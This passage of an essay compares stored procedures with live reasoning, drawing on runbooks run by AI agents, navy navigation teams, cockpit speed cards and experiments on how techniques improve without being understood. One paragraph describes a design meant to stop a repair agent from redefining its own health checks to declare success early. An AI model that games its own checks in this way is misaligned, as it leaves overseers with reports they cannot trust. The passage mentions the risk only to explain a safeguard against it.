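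Google therefore advises engineers to use "load testing rather than tradition" to find out how much traffic a given number of machines can handle. In a load test, engineers run a small copy of the service at and above its target level of traffic and observe how it performs. Quesada Torres and Colish warn that extrapolating from the result can be misleading. If an instance with one processor handles 100 requests per second, two such instances can generally handle 200, but one instance with two processors may not, because something other than the processor may be limiting it.

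Load testing is a stored procedure too. A technician could run the test every month and pass on the result without knowing what it was for, and the team would still order the right number of machines. So a team can protect a stored number against some kinds of change without a live reasoner, if somebody foresaw that kind of change and wrote a test for it. A load test doesn't check whether two is the right number of spare servers. The team would need its outage records and a target to check that, and would have to know that the records and the target were connected.

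### What is in a runbook

A runbook covers a wider range of situations than a capacity rule, and most runbooks have branches. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Microsoft engineers use when a large online service becomes less available. The engineer first finds the most frequent error in the logs and compares it with a list of known problems. If it is not on the list, the engineer checks whether a new version of the software is going out and whether the error comes from a recently changed file. If so, the recommendation is to return to the old version. Otherwise, the engineer compares the service's availability with that of another service it depends on. If the two fell together, the incident goes to the other service's team; otherwise, someone has to investigate from scratch.

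Whoever wrote this guide knew a good deal about how the service fails. It gives the engineer the order of the checks and the conditions for moving between them, but may not give the reasons for either. About 73% of the incidents that Mao and colleagues examined for this guide came from the other service, which the guide has the engineer check last. The checks do not depend on one another, so three people could have done them at the same time. The sequence may only reflect the order in which the writer thought of them.

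Runbooks also go out of date. Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026) report in *FixItFlow* that Microsoft has more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, which over 60,000 people use every month. In an internal study, missing information was the most common complaint, at 32%, followed by broken links at 13% and incorrect instructions at 11%. Mao and colleagues reviewed 92 guides and found that most faults in the database queries were fixed values, such as a time range, that the author had left in the text and that may have been correct when the guide was written.

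### Whether following a runbook takes reasoning

Agre and Chapman (1988), at MIT, asked a general version of this question. *What are plans for?* contrasts two views of using a plan. On the *plan-as-program* view, the user follows the steps mechanically and hands the problem back to the planner if anything goes wrong. In their words, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb". On the *plan-as-communication* view, a plan is more like directions from a friend, which the user has to interpret and can depart from.

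Agre and Chapman's main example is a one-sentence set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. Three people who didn't know the area followed the directions without difficulty, even though they omitted a fence that walkers had to go round and named a street that had no sign at the relevant corner. Walkers also had to know how to cross a road and not mistake a driveway for the first right turn. Agre and Chapman concluded that the writer of any plan relies on countless things that the user already understands.

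They also built a program, Pengi, that plays a video game without making plans. In one situation, the player must kick a block of ice twice to hit an enemy, walking round the block between kicks. A program following a four-step plan makes the second kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because it sees that the block is now in line with the enemy. The two programs may make the same moves, but if the enemy moves away after step three, Pengi has no reason to kick.

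Safety researchers have a similar dispute about how people should use procedures. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) describes two models. In the first, a procedure is the safest and best thought-out way to do a job, following it takes only simple if-then thinking, and organisations become safer by making people comply. In the second, a procedure is a "resource for action", a phrase Dekker takes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued that no procedure can fully specify the circumstances in which people have to use it. On this model, safety comes from people who can judge when a procedure fits and how to adapt it.

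Dekker's example is the checklist airline pilots go through before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, and he saw no technical reason a computer could not do them all. Yet no airliner had a fully automated checklist when he wrote, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, and pilots fit the items in around their other tasks.

Dekker also describes the crash of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After the crew reported smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker uses the case to illustrate a double bind in which people get blamed for being inflexible if they stick to a procedure they should have adapted, and for breaking the rules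 if they adapt it and fail. He doesn't claim that the co-pilot's plan would have worked.

The evidence for the second model is mixed. Dekker objects that studies which blame accidents on broken rules look only at accidents, so they can't show how often people break rules safely. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to Halifax. Aircraft carriers are better evidence, because their crews had a remarkable safety record in dangerous work and had written down very little about how to do it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) write in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that ample evidence shows departing from rules can be safer in non-standard situations, though two of the five works they cite for this are Dekker's own.

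A study of 92 troubleshooting guides by Mao and colleagues provides some evidence from outside aviation. Engineers used the guides frequently and evidently managed with them, but the researchers judged most of them unfit for automation. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the faults, typically because they didn't describe the action or gave a condition without a number. Engineers who know their service can fill such gaps without noticing them. Many runbooks in use are therefore communications in Agre and Chapman's sense, even if they look like programs.

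### An engineer and a script

The difference between the two views is clearest when an engineer and a script have the same instruction. To *drain* a group of servers is to stop sending it traffic, a common way to protect users when the group is faulty. Suppose a runbook says to drain any instance with an error rate above 5%. At the busiest hour of the day, two of the service's eleven instances are already down, and a third reaches an error rate of 6%.

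A script drains the instance that is returning errors. That leaves eight instances for traffic that needs nine, and the overload may do more harm than the errors did. An engineer who knows what draining does might first check the load on the other eight, and perhaps decide to tolerate the errors for an hour, but one who is new to the team or has just woken up at three in the morning might do exactly what the script did. A runbook lets its user act without reasoning, and a user who does reason needs some knowledge that the text lacks.

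The script's author could also have foreseen this. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes draining as low-risk in normal conditions but potentially high-risk during a regional peak. Google sends every such request through a control program that first uses fixed code to check whether enough capacity is available. The check is the same for people and AI agents. It stores the part of the engineer's reasoning that matters most here, so a script subject to the check would leave the third instance running. The check would not help with dangers nobody had foreseen, and for those Google still wants something that can reason.

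### AI agents that follow runbooks

Companies have begun to give runbooks to language models, which can interpret unclear instructions that a script can't. In StepFly, the system that Mao and colleagues built at Microsoft, experienced engineers write the guide and a language model agent carries it out. Another model first turns the text into a chart of steps and conditions, which the engineers check. It also turns the long database queries into templates, so the agent only has to fill in values. A scheduling program then gives the agent one step at a time, and the agent may work only on that step.

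The researchers tested this on 80 real incidents and 15 guides, which engineers had first rewritten for clarity. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, StepFly succeeded 94% of the time. A simpler agent with the same guides and model, which had to decide for itself how to move through the steps, succeeded 71% of the time. It often stopped halfway or wrote faulty queries. So an agent that could reason did better when a stored chart settled some of the decisions in advance.

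The size of the gap is partly due to the scoring. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached the right conclusion by the same path as a human expert, so finding the cause by a sensible shortcut would have counted as a failure. More than 70 teams at Microsoft have adopted a prototype, and Mao and colleagues report that the median time to mitigate an incident has fallen by about 34%. The agent mostly reads logs and measurements, and engineers review its conclusions before they change anything.

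Google allows its agents to act as well as diagnose. The white paper ranks them on a scale from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent handles a whole incident by itself. At L2 an agent can make a change after a person approves the plan, and at L3 it can act without approval in well-defined situations.

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage at roughly L2. Google's Gemini model reads the alert and recommends a playbook for restarting the affected program. The engineer approves, but the restart fails. Gemini then identifies the program as the only one failing in its group of machines, which suggests that the fault is in the program rather than the machines. It searches recent changes and finds an error in a new configuration. A script would have stopped when the restart failed, but Gemini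 used the failure as evidence. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expect the human approval step to change as engineers gain confidence in the agents. Their example is a demonstration, and they don't report how often Gemini gets this right.

### AI agents that write runbooks

Engineers tend to put off updating runbooks, so several groups have tried giving the task to an agent. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe a trial with eight engineers at Amazon Web Services. When an incident ticket arrived, an agent had to consult the runbook before using any other tool, and then posted its advice. In the second half of the trial, another agent compared this advice with what had solved the problem and suggested changes to the runbook. The engineers decided which suggestions to turn into edits, and a colleague reviewed each edit.

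The trial covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks, and its results are weaker than the account of them suggests. D'Antonio and Xie report a reduction in the time to resolve incidents, but the weekly averages vary widely, and two of the worst weeks for automatic alarms came near the end. Engineers made 28 changes to the runbook in the first eight weeks and 21 in the next nine, even though they had twice as many tickets in the later period and the second agent was making suggestions. The researchers concede that their figures don't prove the system led to more or better updates. The engineers still liked the system and wanted to keep it.

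The agent once proposed a step to check a log file that didn't exist, apparently because it had generalized from another service's runbook, and a human reviewer rejected it. Another time, a rogue internal library caused a failure that no runbook covered. The agent found only a loosely related page, so the engineer on call solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because this can reinforce a bad solution. They had no way to remove stale advice, and the runbook grew by a third during the trial.

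At Microsoft, Unnikrishnan and colleagues gave the model much less freedom. Their system, FixItFlow, writes new guides from the comments engineers left while working on past incidents. The model has to copy every command exactly. If an engineer wrote only that they had restarted a service, the model must note in the guide that the command is missing and may not supply one. The means therefore come from people who were reasoning during an earlier incident, and the model collects and arranges them. This rules out invented commands, but presumably also preserves any old dates or server names in the copied ones.

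Engineers were not impressed with the generated guides. Of the 26 who rated them, 62% found them clear, 42% accurate and 23% complete. Thirteen answered a question about adopting a guide with minor edits, and none of them wanted to. Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers resolved incidents 2.3 times faster when a guide existed. That figure comes from incidents with linked guides in general, so it doesn't show that the generated ones save time. Incidents with guides may also be more familiar, and so faster to resolve even without a guide.

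In *AI in SRE*, an article that accompanies Google's white paper, Malesevic and Heiser say that Google's agents already improve playbooks based on how engineers use them during incidents, and write new ones afterwards. The article gives no results. Malesevic and Heiser require an agent to be able to explain why it took an action and which alternatives it rejected, which is more than most runbooks offer. They also see no need to replace conventional automation that already works.

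Li, Anderson and colleagues at the University of Washington built the most independent agent, the Self-Defining Operator (*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, 2026). A person first describes in ordinary language what it means for an application to be healthy. One part of the agent gets the application running, and another writes small programs, called detectors, that check whether it is healthy. When a detector reports trouble, a language model investigates and repairs the fault. It then writes a playbook for next time and a new detector that recognizes the same fault and points to the playbook.

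Suppose a program fails because a configuration file it refers to is missing. The first time, the model must form hypotheses and test them one by one. Afterwards, a detector looks for missing files of this kind and, when it finds one, gives the model the right playbook and the names of the program and the file. In tests on eleven open-source applications, this stored experience cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. The faults came from a benchmark, so the saving in a real company could differ.

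While nothing is wrong, the detectors run as ordinary code, without a language model. The model still reasons when it uses a playbook, since two faults with the same symptoms can have different causes. The agent saves its playbooks and detectors with the application's source code, where engineers can read and edit them, but nobody has to approve them.

As a precaution against an agent grading its own work, Li and colleagues designed the system so that the part that repairs faults did not write the original health checks and can't redefine them to declare success early. Those checks depend on the description a person gave at the start and can miss faults, much as SHOP2 could leave a package on the truck if its programmer forgot the unloading step. When the checks miss a fault, an engineer has to notice it and call the agent manually, and the agent then writes a detector for it.

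## How a navy navigation team fixes a ship's position

When a US Navy ship enters harbour, up to ten people on the bridge work together to find its position about every three minutes. Some of them handle only one small part of the procedure, whereas an engineer can follow a whole runbook alone.

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins first watched a navy navigation team at work in November 1980. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) recalls going up to the bridge for fresh air on the way in to Seattle, after most of a week below the waterline studying the crew of the ship's steam plant. He began a proper study in 1984, while working for the navy as a civilian psychologist, and his experience as a navigator in yacht races helped. He invented the names of his main ship, the *Palau*, and its crew, but took their conversations from audio recordings.

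Hutchins had meant to study how individuals think while they work. After his first study period at sea, he realized how much it mattered that the team divided up the thinking. *Distributed cognition* is his view that a team and its tools can carry out a computation that no member carries out alone. He uses "computation" broadly, to mean information passing from one medium to another and changing form. For example, the direction of a lighthouse becomes a number on a scale, then a few spoken words, an entry in a log, the angle of a plotting arm and a pencil line on a chart.

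### One fix, step by step

A *bearing* is the direction of an object, in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 90°, it is due east of the ship, so the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs due west from the lighthouse. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a study guide to the book, explains that one such line leaves the ship's place on it open, while a second line crosses the first at a single point. In symbols, with $x$ and $a$ measured eastwards and $y$ and $b$ northwards, a ship at $(x,y)$ that sees a landmark at $(a,b)$ on bearing $\theta$ satisfies

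$$(a-x)\cos\theta=(b-y)\sin\theta$$

Two landmarks give two equations, which is normally enough to find $x$ and $y$. The team solves them with a pencil.

Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, reviewed Hutchins's book separately, and Bazerman's review sets out who does what. Slightly simplified, the duties are as follows:

| Team member | When | What the member does |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation reporter | The next fix is due | Gives the call over the intercom |
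| Two bearing observers, one on each side of the ship | They hear the call | Sight three landmarks between them, read off the bearings and report them over the circuit |
| Recorder | A bearing comes in | Writes it in the log and repeats it aloud |
| Plotter | The recorder repeats a bearing | Sets the plotting arm, called a hoey, to that angle and draws the line on the chart |
| Depth operator | The others are taking the fix | Measures the depth of the water and records it |

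The plotter then extends the ship's track to show where it should be at the next fix. At 12 knots, that is about 1,200 yards further along the present course.

Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the team always plots a third as a check. If an observer misreads the bearing of a landmark 4,000 yards away by 3°, the line on the chart shifts by about 210 yards. Two lines alone would still cross at a point, but in the wrong place. Three accurate lines form a small triangle, and an error in any of them usually makes it bigger. The plotter can't tell from a big triangle which bearing is wrong, but can compare it with the depth, the radar and the position projected from the last fix.

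Each duty in the table has the form "when this happens, do that". Hutchins calls the team a "production system" in the contents of *Cognition in the Wild*, as listed by TextbookRush. In computing, a production system is a program made up of rules that each pair a condition with an action. The bearing observers do not need to know that the plotter comes after the recorder. A navigator working alone has to remember the order of the steps, but the team follows it even if nobody on the bridge is thinking about it, because the plotter has nothing to draw until the recorder speaks.

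Still, the rules have to fit together. Bazerman credits this to naval regulations, standard training, the habits of the particular ship, and instruments that took centuries to develop. The procedure is therefore the work of many people. It is also looser in practice than in the table. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter that Hutchins published in 1990, reports that the real division of labour looked very little like the official one because people often helped with each other's tasks.

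### What the tools store

The three minutes between fixes make it easy to calculate speed. Navigators measure the distance between two fixes in yards and drop two zeros, so 1,200 yards means 12 knots. This is the *three-minute rule*. A knot is one nautical mile an hour, a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. For a distance of $d$ yards,

$$\text{speed in knots}\approx\frac{d/2000}{3/60}=\frac{d}{100}$$

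A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so the rule overstates the speed by a little over 1%, which is rarely a problem in a harbour. The error is much larger if the team starts taking fixes every two minutes and a user who doesn't know the derivation keeps dividing by 100. At the same speed, the ship now covers 800 yards between fixes, and dropping two zeros gives 8 knots instead of 12. Someone who knows where the 100 came from can work out that the new divisor is about 67.

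Other tools make certain mistakes impossible. Someone working out speed on paper or with a calculator has to decide what to divide by what, and may multiply distance by time instead. Kennebec Captain's *Nautical Slide Rule* (2009), a post on a ship captain's blog, quotes Hutchins's explanation that a nautical slide rule prevents this mistake because its scales can only produce correct relations between distance, speed and time. The captain presumably knows the formula well, but he might get it wrong at three in the morning, before his first cup of coffee, so he uses the slide rule to check the speed he needs to reach port on schedule.

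Hutchins thinks such tools replace one task with another that people find easier, such as lining up two marks, rather than making their users cleverer. The designer of the slide rule's scales built in the knowledge that speed is distance divided by time, so users can benefit from it with much less understanding.

The team also does some of its calculations before it needs them, when it is less busy. It corrects the chart, draws the intended track into harbour, plots graphs of tides and currents, and compiles a table of the magnetic compass's errors. Hutchins describes this as preparing both partial results and the means of computation in advance. A tide graph is useful only for the day it covers, while the compass table lasts until something changes the ship's magnetism.

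### Speed cards in a cockpit

Airline pilots have a simpler version of the same arrangement. As an airliner slows to land, its wings must change shape or they will stop holding it up, so the crew extend panels called slats and flaps in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 looked up these speeds in a booklet of cards, usually with one card for every 2,000 pounds of weight.

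The card for 122,000 pounds lists 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40°. The pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a gauge, finds the right card and props it up where both pilots can see it. Both then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials to match the card. When the needle nears a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting and the other moves the lever.

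The card lists speeds that its author matched to the weight beforehand, without the aerodynamics behind them. The pilot only has to select the correct weight to get the correct speeds. Selecting the wrong weight makes the whole set of speeds wrong, but either pilot can check the weight printed on the card against the gauge a few inches away. In more than a hundred flights as an observer, Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds.

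Some features of the procedure serve purposes that their designers probably did not have. One pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the lever. Hutchins thinks this was originally meant to let the first pilot keep both hands on the controls, but it also gives the second pilot a chance to notice that the speed is wrong. On the final approach, the second pilot must call out if the speed is more than five knots off target. One of the markers on the airspeed dial is about ten knots wide at its base, so the pilot can simply check whether the needle is pointing at any part of it. An engineer who had written the specifications for a similar dial, on the Boeing 757 and 767, told Hutchins that the specifications did not set this width. The engineers had drawn the marker wide enough to find easily and narrow enough not to hide the scale.

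### When the gyrocompass failed

A card or table helps with the changes its author expected, but the *Palau*'s team met one that its usual procedure did not cover. An engineering breakdown disabled the ship's gyrocompass while it was entering harbour. The observers had used the gyrocompass to read bearings directly from true north. Now they could measure only *relative bearings*, which are angles from the ship's bow, and somebody had to convert these before the plotter could use them.

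The conversion starts from the magnetic compass. Its reading needs one correction for *deviation*, the error due to the ship's own magnetism, and another for *variation*, the local difference between magnetic and true north. TextbookRush's list of contents gives the textbook sequence as three sums:

$$C+D=M,\qquad M+V=T,\qquad T+RB=TB$$

Here $C$ is the compass heading, $M$ the magnetic heading, $T$ the true heading, $RB$ the relative bearing and $TB$ the true bearing that the plotter wants. Suppose the compass reads 95°, the deviation is 2° and the variation 14°. The true heading is 111°, so a landmark 50° to the right of the bow has a true bearing of 161°.

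A team that repeated the whole sequence for each of three landmarks would do nine additions per fix. The first two sums are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its heading, so a team that did them once and then added each relative bearing would need only five additions. It could also split the work, with one person keeping track of the true heading and another adding the bearings.

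Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically before settling on a new, stable way of working that, in retrospect, looked like something a good designer would have come up with. He found that the team members had thought through some of it, but the division of the mental work came about without reflection, as each person adapted to what they took to be the demands of the moment. He concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it.

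For example, one sailor might add up the heading before the next bearing arrives, and so pass on the total rather than its parts. The other might find this quicker and start waiting for the total. Neither would have thought about the team's efficiency, but together they would have cut the additions from nine to five. If the habit lasted, the team would have a new stored procedure that nobody designed, similar on a small scale to the techniques that people improve without understanding them.

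On a modest reading, Hutchins's claim is that the team was already using the arrangement before anyone could have described it. This doesn't require an organisation to know things, but it is still hard to prove. Recordings capture what people said and did, and they might not show that a sailor thought of a better arrangement before quietly adopting it. The evidence also comes from a single incident.

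The claim also covers only how the team divided the work. The people doing the conversion knew that the plotter needed true bearings, and they had learned somewhere how to get them from a magnetic compass. A crew who knew only the duties in the table would have had no rule to apply. The recovery depended on several people reasoning at the time, each about a small part of the problem, though perhaps none of them was thinking about how to divide the work.

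### Who knows what the bearings mean

*Learning from Error*, by Seifert and Hutchins, provides some support for the view that nobody on the bridge represents the whole task. They studied navigation teams on several ships and found that the observers, who read the bearings, often acted like meter readers. To them, a bearing may be just three digits on a scale. They knew what the numbers were for but had little reason to think about it while reading them, so they often passed on bearings that they could have recognized as implausible.

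To draw the line, the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and combine it with two others, so if a bearing is bad, the three lines form a bad triangle. Seifert and Hutchins were surprised by how many errors the teams made, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them before they affected the result.

This was partly because of how navy careers work. Beginners start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to recording and plotting. Information travels through the team in the same order, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins remark that this overlap was apparently not intentional, although it is one of the team's best protections. A navy that recruited trained plotters directly might lose this protection without realizing it.

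One of their examples shows what the senior members add. At noon, with the ship directly west of a harbour, someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance, which put the mark far out to sea. If the ship was 10 miles out and making 10 knots, the mark would be 40 miles from the harbour, and the ship would reach it at three o'clock and get home at seven. The right method is to set aside the one hour the ship needs to get home from its present position, then spend half of the remaining three hours going west.

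The novice had a sound procedure for measuring how far a ship can go in a given time, but used it on the wrong problem. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected at once that a ship due back at four could not keep going west until it reached the point the novice had calculated. He did not need to redo the calculation to see that the answer would not get the ship back on time.

Some ships assign this kind of checking to an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who takes no part in the calculations but watches how the team does them and asks whether the result fits the world outside. Seifert and Hutchins note that an evaluator who joined in could reduce the number of errors, but the team would then probably catch fewer of those it did make. They see the captain's role similarly, as monitoring the task instead of doing it. The bridge team may also get a separate estimate of the ship's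 position from a team below. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, a contributor who knew navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 confirms Hutchins's account and adds that another team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time.

So several people on the bridge understand the whole procedure. Bazerman is more cautious, writing that senior members may understand everyone's work and how it fits together, but that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment. One person can also do the calculation alone. Seifert and Hutchins note that one person navigates for most of a voyage, and that a team takes over near land because the work may become too much for one person. According to *The American Practical Navigator*, a single navigator on a civilian ship must often both take the bearings and plot them.

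An observer can take perfect bearings without knowing which port the ship is bound for. A fix is a good example of an instrumental subgoal, because knowing the ship's position is useful wherever it is going. The end that the fixes serve is in the minds of the captain, who answers for where the ship goes, and the conning officer, who directs its movements. It is also on the chart, where the team has drawn the intended track in advance. If a fix falls to one side of the track, the conning officer has a reason to alter course. With a different track, the same fix would lead to a different order. The track is thus part of a goal-representing component, although it affects the ship's course only when an officer acts on it.

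### Does it help to call the team a computer?

Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired Hutchins's account of navigation but argued that it would be no less convincing without the cognitive vocabulary. Sociologists already had explanations of how people coordinate their work, such as Talcott Parsons's theory that they follow shared rules and norms. More broadly, Button thought that cognitive science was wrong to treat the mind as a computer, and that Hutchins was about to repeat the mistake with society.

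The broader objection is only partly fair. Hutchins says he makes no special commitment about what kind of computation goes on inside individuals. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book, took him to be claiming that computers may be good models of social and cultural systems but not of human thought. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins repeats his charge that cognitive science made a "category error" about the properties of a person. This falls short of endorsing the computer model of the mind. Button could still reply that Hutchins merely applies the computer model to the ship's bridge instead of the sailor's head.

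His first objection is harder to answer. Ordinary language is enough to say that the third bearing exposes errors, that the slide rule prevents some of them, and that the plotter understands numbers the observer only reads out. Locating the means-end knowledge does not require deciding whether a team thinks.

The theory may still be useful in other ways. Halverson compared it with a rival, activity theory, and judged both by their descriptive, rhetorical, inferential and application power. Button's objection mainly concerns descriptive power. As an example of application, Seifert and Hutchins followed the bearing as it changed form and saw that it lost its meaning at the observer's scale. They proposed displaying the full circle of directions there, instead of only part of it, to remind observers that the digits stand for a direction. The proposal is sensible, but an experienced sailor might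 have thought of it without any theory.

A set of computer simulations in *Cognition in the Wild* is a better example of what the theory can add. Hutchins modelled groups as communities of simple neural networks, varied how much they communicated, and found that more communication was not always better for the group. He looked for this result because he was treating groups as systems that compute, and it would be hard to get by describing one ship, however well. But sailors might behave differently from simulated networks.

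## Techniques improved by people who did not understand them

The sailors on the *Palau* found a better division of labour without planning it, but together they understood the calculation. Other techniques work well even though their users cannot say why, and perhaps nobody ever could. According to the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich introduces *causal opacity* with the example of how people in the Amazon prepare bitter cassava, or manioc, a starchy root that can poison anyone who eats it raw. A practice is causally opaque when people cannot see how its steps bring about its result.

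### Bitter cassava

The root's cells contain two chemicals, linamarin and linamarase, that do nothing until something damages the cells. They then react and release cyanide. The steps that cooks follow, as listed in BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, each deal with some of it:

| Step | What it does to the cyanide |
|---|---|
| Grate the root | Breaks the cells, so the chemicals react and cyanide escapes into the air |
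| Wash the pulp | Releases more cyanide and rinses it out |
| Boil the liquid | Drives off the cyanide that the water has picked up |
| Leave the solid part for two days | Gives the reaction time to continue |
| Bake it | Removes much of what is left |

A cook can notice what the early steps do. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* points out that the process up to and including boiling removes most of the cyanide, which makes the cassava less bitter and prevents sudden, violent sickness. The later steps are harder to learn from experience because the cassava by then has no noticeable sign of cyanide. The cyanide that remains can still damage the nerves of someone who eats it for months or years.

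Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying cassava, so a cook also has a good reason to stop early. Suppose that skipping the last two steps gave one person in a hundred a crippling illness each year. A household of six that skipped them would have about a 55% chance of seeing no case in ten years. If somebody did fall ill, it might be long after the change in cooking, and the household could blame many other things. Few people can compare the results of following and skipping the steps. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR notes that hardly anyone in these communities has seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs from the practice. Cooks who have to explain the steps say that this is their culture, according to the BBC.

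Henrich's explanation is *selection*, which means that people keep the variants of a procedure that do well and drop the rest, whether or not anyone knows why they do well. Perhaps some households left the pulp standing because they were busy or liked the taste, and their children grew up healthier. Neighbours who copied successful families would then have copied their cooking too. Repeated over many generations, this could build up a long procedure that nobody had worked out.

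Somebody may also have worked out the reason for the last steps. An observant cook might have fed the pulp to animals, or noticed more illness in years when people were in a hurry. Amazonians also domesticated cassava, and it is hard to breed a plant for thousands of years without paying attention to how bitter it is. What cooks say now is good evidence that they don't know the reason, but much weaker evidence about what the first people to take those steps knew.

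### A wheel on a sloping track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment designed to observe a technique improving from the beginning. They built a wheel with four spokes and put a weight of about 100 grams on each. Each weight had twelve positions, so there were $12^4=20{,}736$ arrangements. The task was to make the wheel roll as fast as possible down about a metre of sloping rails. The researchers chose a wheel because Western students tend to be bad at predicting how wheels move.

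Two things determine the speed. One is the *moment of inertia*, which measures how strongly the wheel resists changes in its spin. If $I_0$ is the moment of inertia without the weights, $m$ is the mass of one weight and $r_1$ to $r_4$ are the weights' distances from the axis, then roughly

$$I=I_0+m(r_1^2+r_2^2+r_3^2+r_4^2)$$

Moving a weight from the innermost position, 6.5 cm from the axis, to the outermost, about 37 cm from it, multiplies its contribution to the moment of inertia by about 33, which makes the wheel slower. The centre of mass also affects the wheel's speed. A wheel that rolls to the right gets a better start if its top and right weights are further out than the others, but moving them out also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise. In a later computer simulation of the task, the best wheel had the top weight in position 5, the right one in position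 3 and the other two as far in as they would go.

The participants were 140 students from universities in Lille, arranged in chains of five. Each student had five trials. In each trial, the student set the weights' positions on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights and released the wheel, and the computer displayed the wheel's speed. Everyone except the first student in a chain could also see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid students for their own speeds and for the next student's, which gave them a reason to pass on good arrangements.

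After the five trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of the two would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. In fourteen of the chains, students passed on only arrangements and speeds, with these average results:

| | First student | Fifth student | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 |
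| Correct predictions | 4.60 | 4.47 | 10 |

The chains closed more than two-thirds of the gap between the first students' wheels and the best possible wheel, while test scores hardly changed. Random guessing would have got 3.3 pairs right, so the students did understand something. The estimate of how understanding changed is rather imprecise, and is compatible with a gain of 0.25 correct answers from each student to the next, or one extra pair by the fifth student.

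Students in the other fourteen chains also wrote a theory of up to 340 characters for the next person. Their wheels improved about as quickly, and understanding again barely changed, though it was slightly better at the very end of the chain. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 read that the weights should be close to the axis, 17 read about the centre of mass, 6 read about both, and 18 read something irrelevant. Students who read about only one of the two principles mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and then did better on the test questions about that principle and worse on the others.

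Cognitect's advice to record the reasons for a decision assumes that the writer knows them. Here, a partial rationale didn't make the wheels slower, but it discouraged students from finding the rest of the explanation. The researchers suspect it would do more harm with a technology that depends on many variables instead of two.

### How copying and selection work

A chain can improve its wheel by repeating a few steps:

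1. A student sees two earlier arrangements and their speeds.
2. The student starts from the faster one and moves one or more weights.
3. The wheel rolls, and the computer displays the new speed.
4. The student keeps the change if the wheel went faster, and otherwise goes back or tries something else.
5. The last two arrangements pass to the next student, who does the same.

None of these steps requires a theory of wheels. Suppose that every arrangement had a random score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a chain never lost its best one. The expected best score after $n$ different trials would be

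$$E(\text{best of }n)=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

That is 0.83 after the first student's five trials and 0.96 after all twenty-five. Results in real chains can get worse, because students pass on only their last two arrangements and may end with a failed experiment.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran two online experiments with 450 people each for *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. One group worked on a simulated wheel, another set four abstract sliders that followed the same hidden physics, and a third set sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, leaving no pattern to understand. Payoffs still rose in the third group, by an average of 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum was 40 pence.

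Reasoning helped, but less than it first appeared to. In the first experiment, people with a real pattern to find earned about 11 pence more per trial than those with shuffled payoffs. Much of this advantage came from a lucky start, because many people began by setting all four sliders to the same distance, and wheels like that always roll. For the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight heavier and asked for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came in the first three generations. In both experiments, participants who could see a wheel did no better than those who saw only sliders.

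The students in the Lille experiment wanted a fast wheel because the researchers paid for speed, and this goal determined which arrangements they kept. If the researchers had paid for slow wheels, the same steps would have led to different arrangements. Together, the students' wish and the score on the screen were therefore a goal-representing component, like the target score when a program improves an AI agent's skills by trial and error.

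Cassava processing may have served an end that nobody had in mind. A family that copies its healthiest neighbours wants to be healthy, but it does not have to connect its health with leaving pulp to stand for two days. If families that skip the step become ill and others stop copying them, the step can spread without anyone wanting to avoid slow cyanide poisoning or knowing that it exists. An observer could still identify the step's purpose by looking at why it survived.

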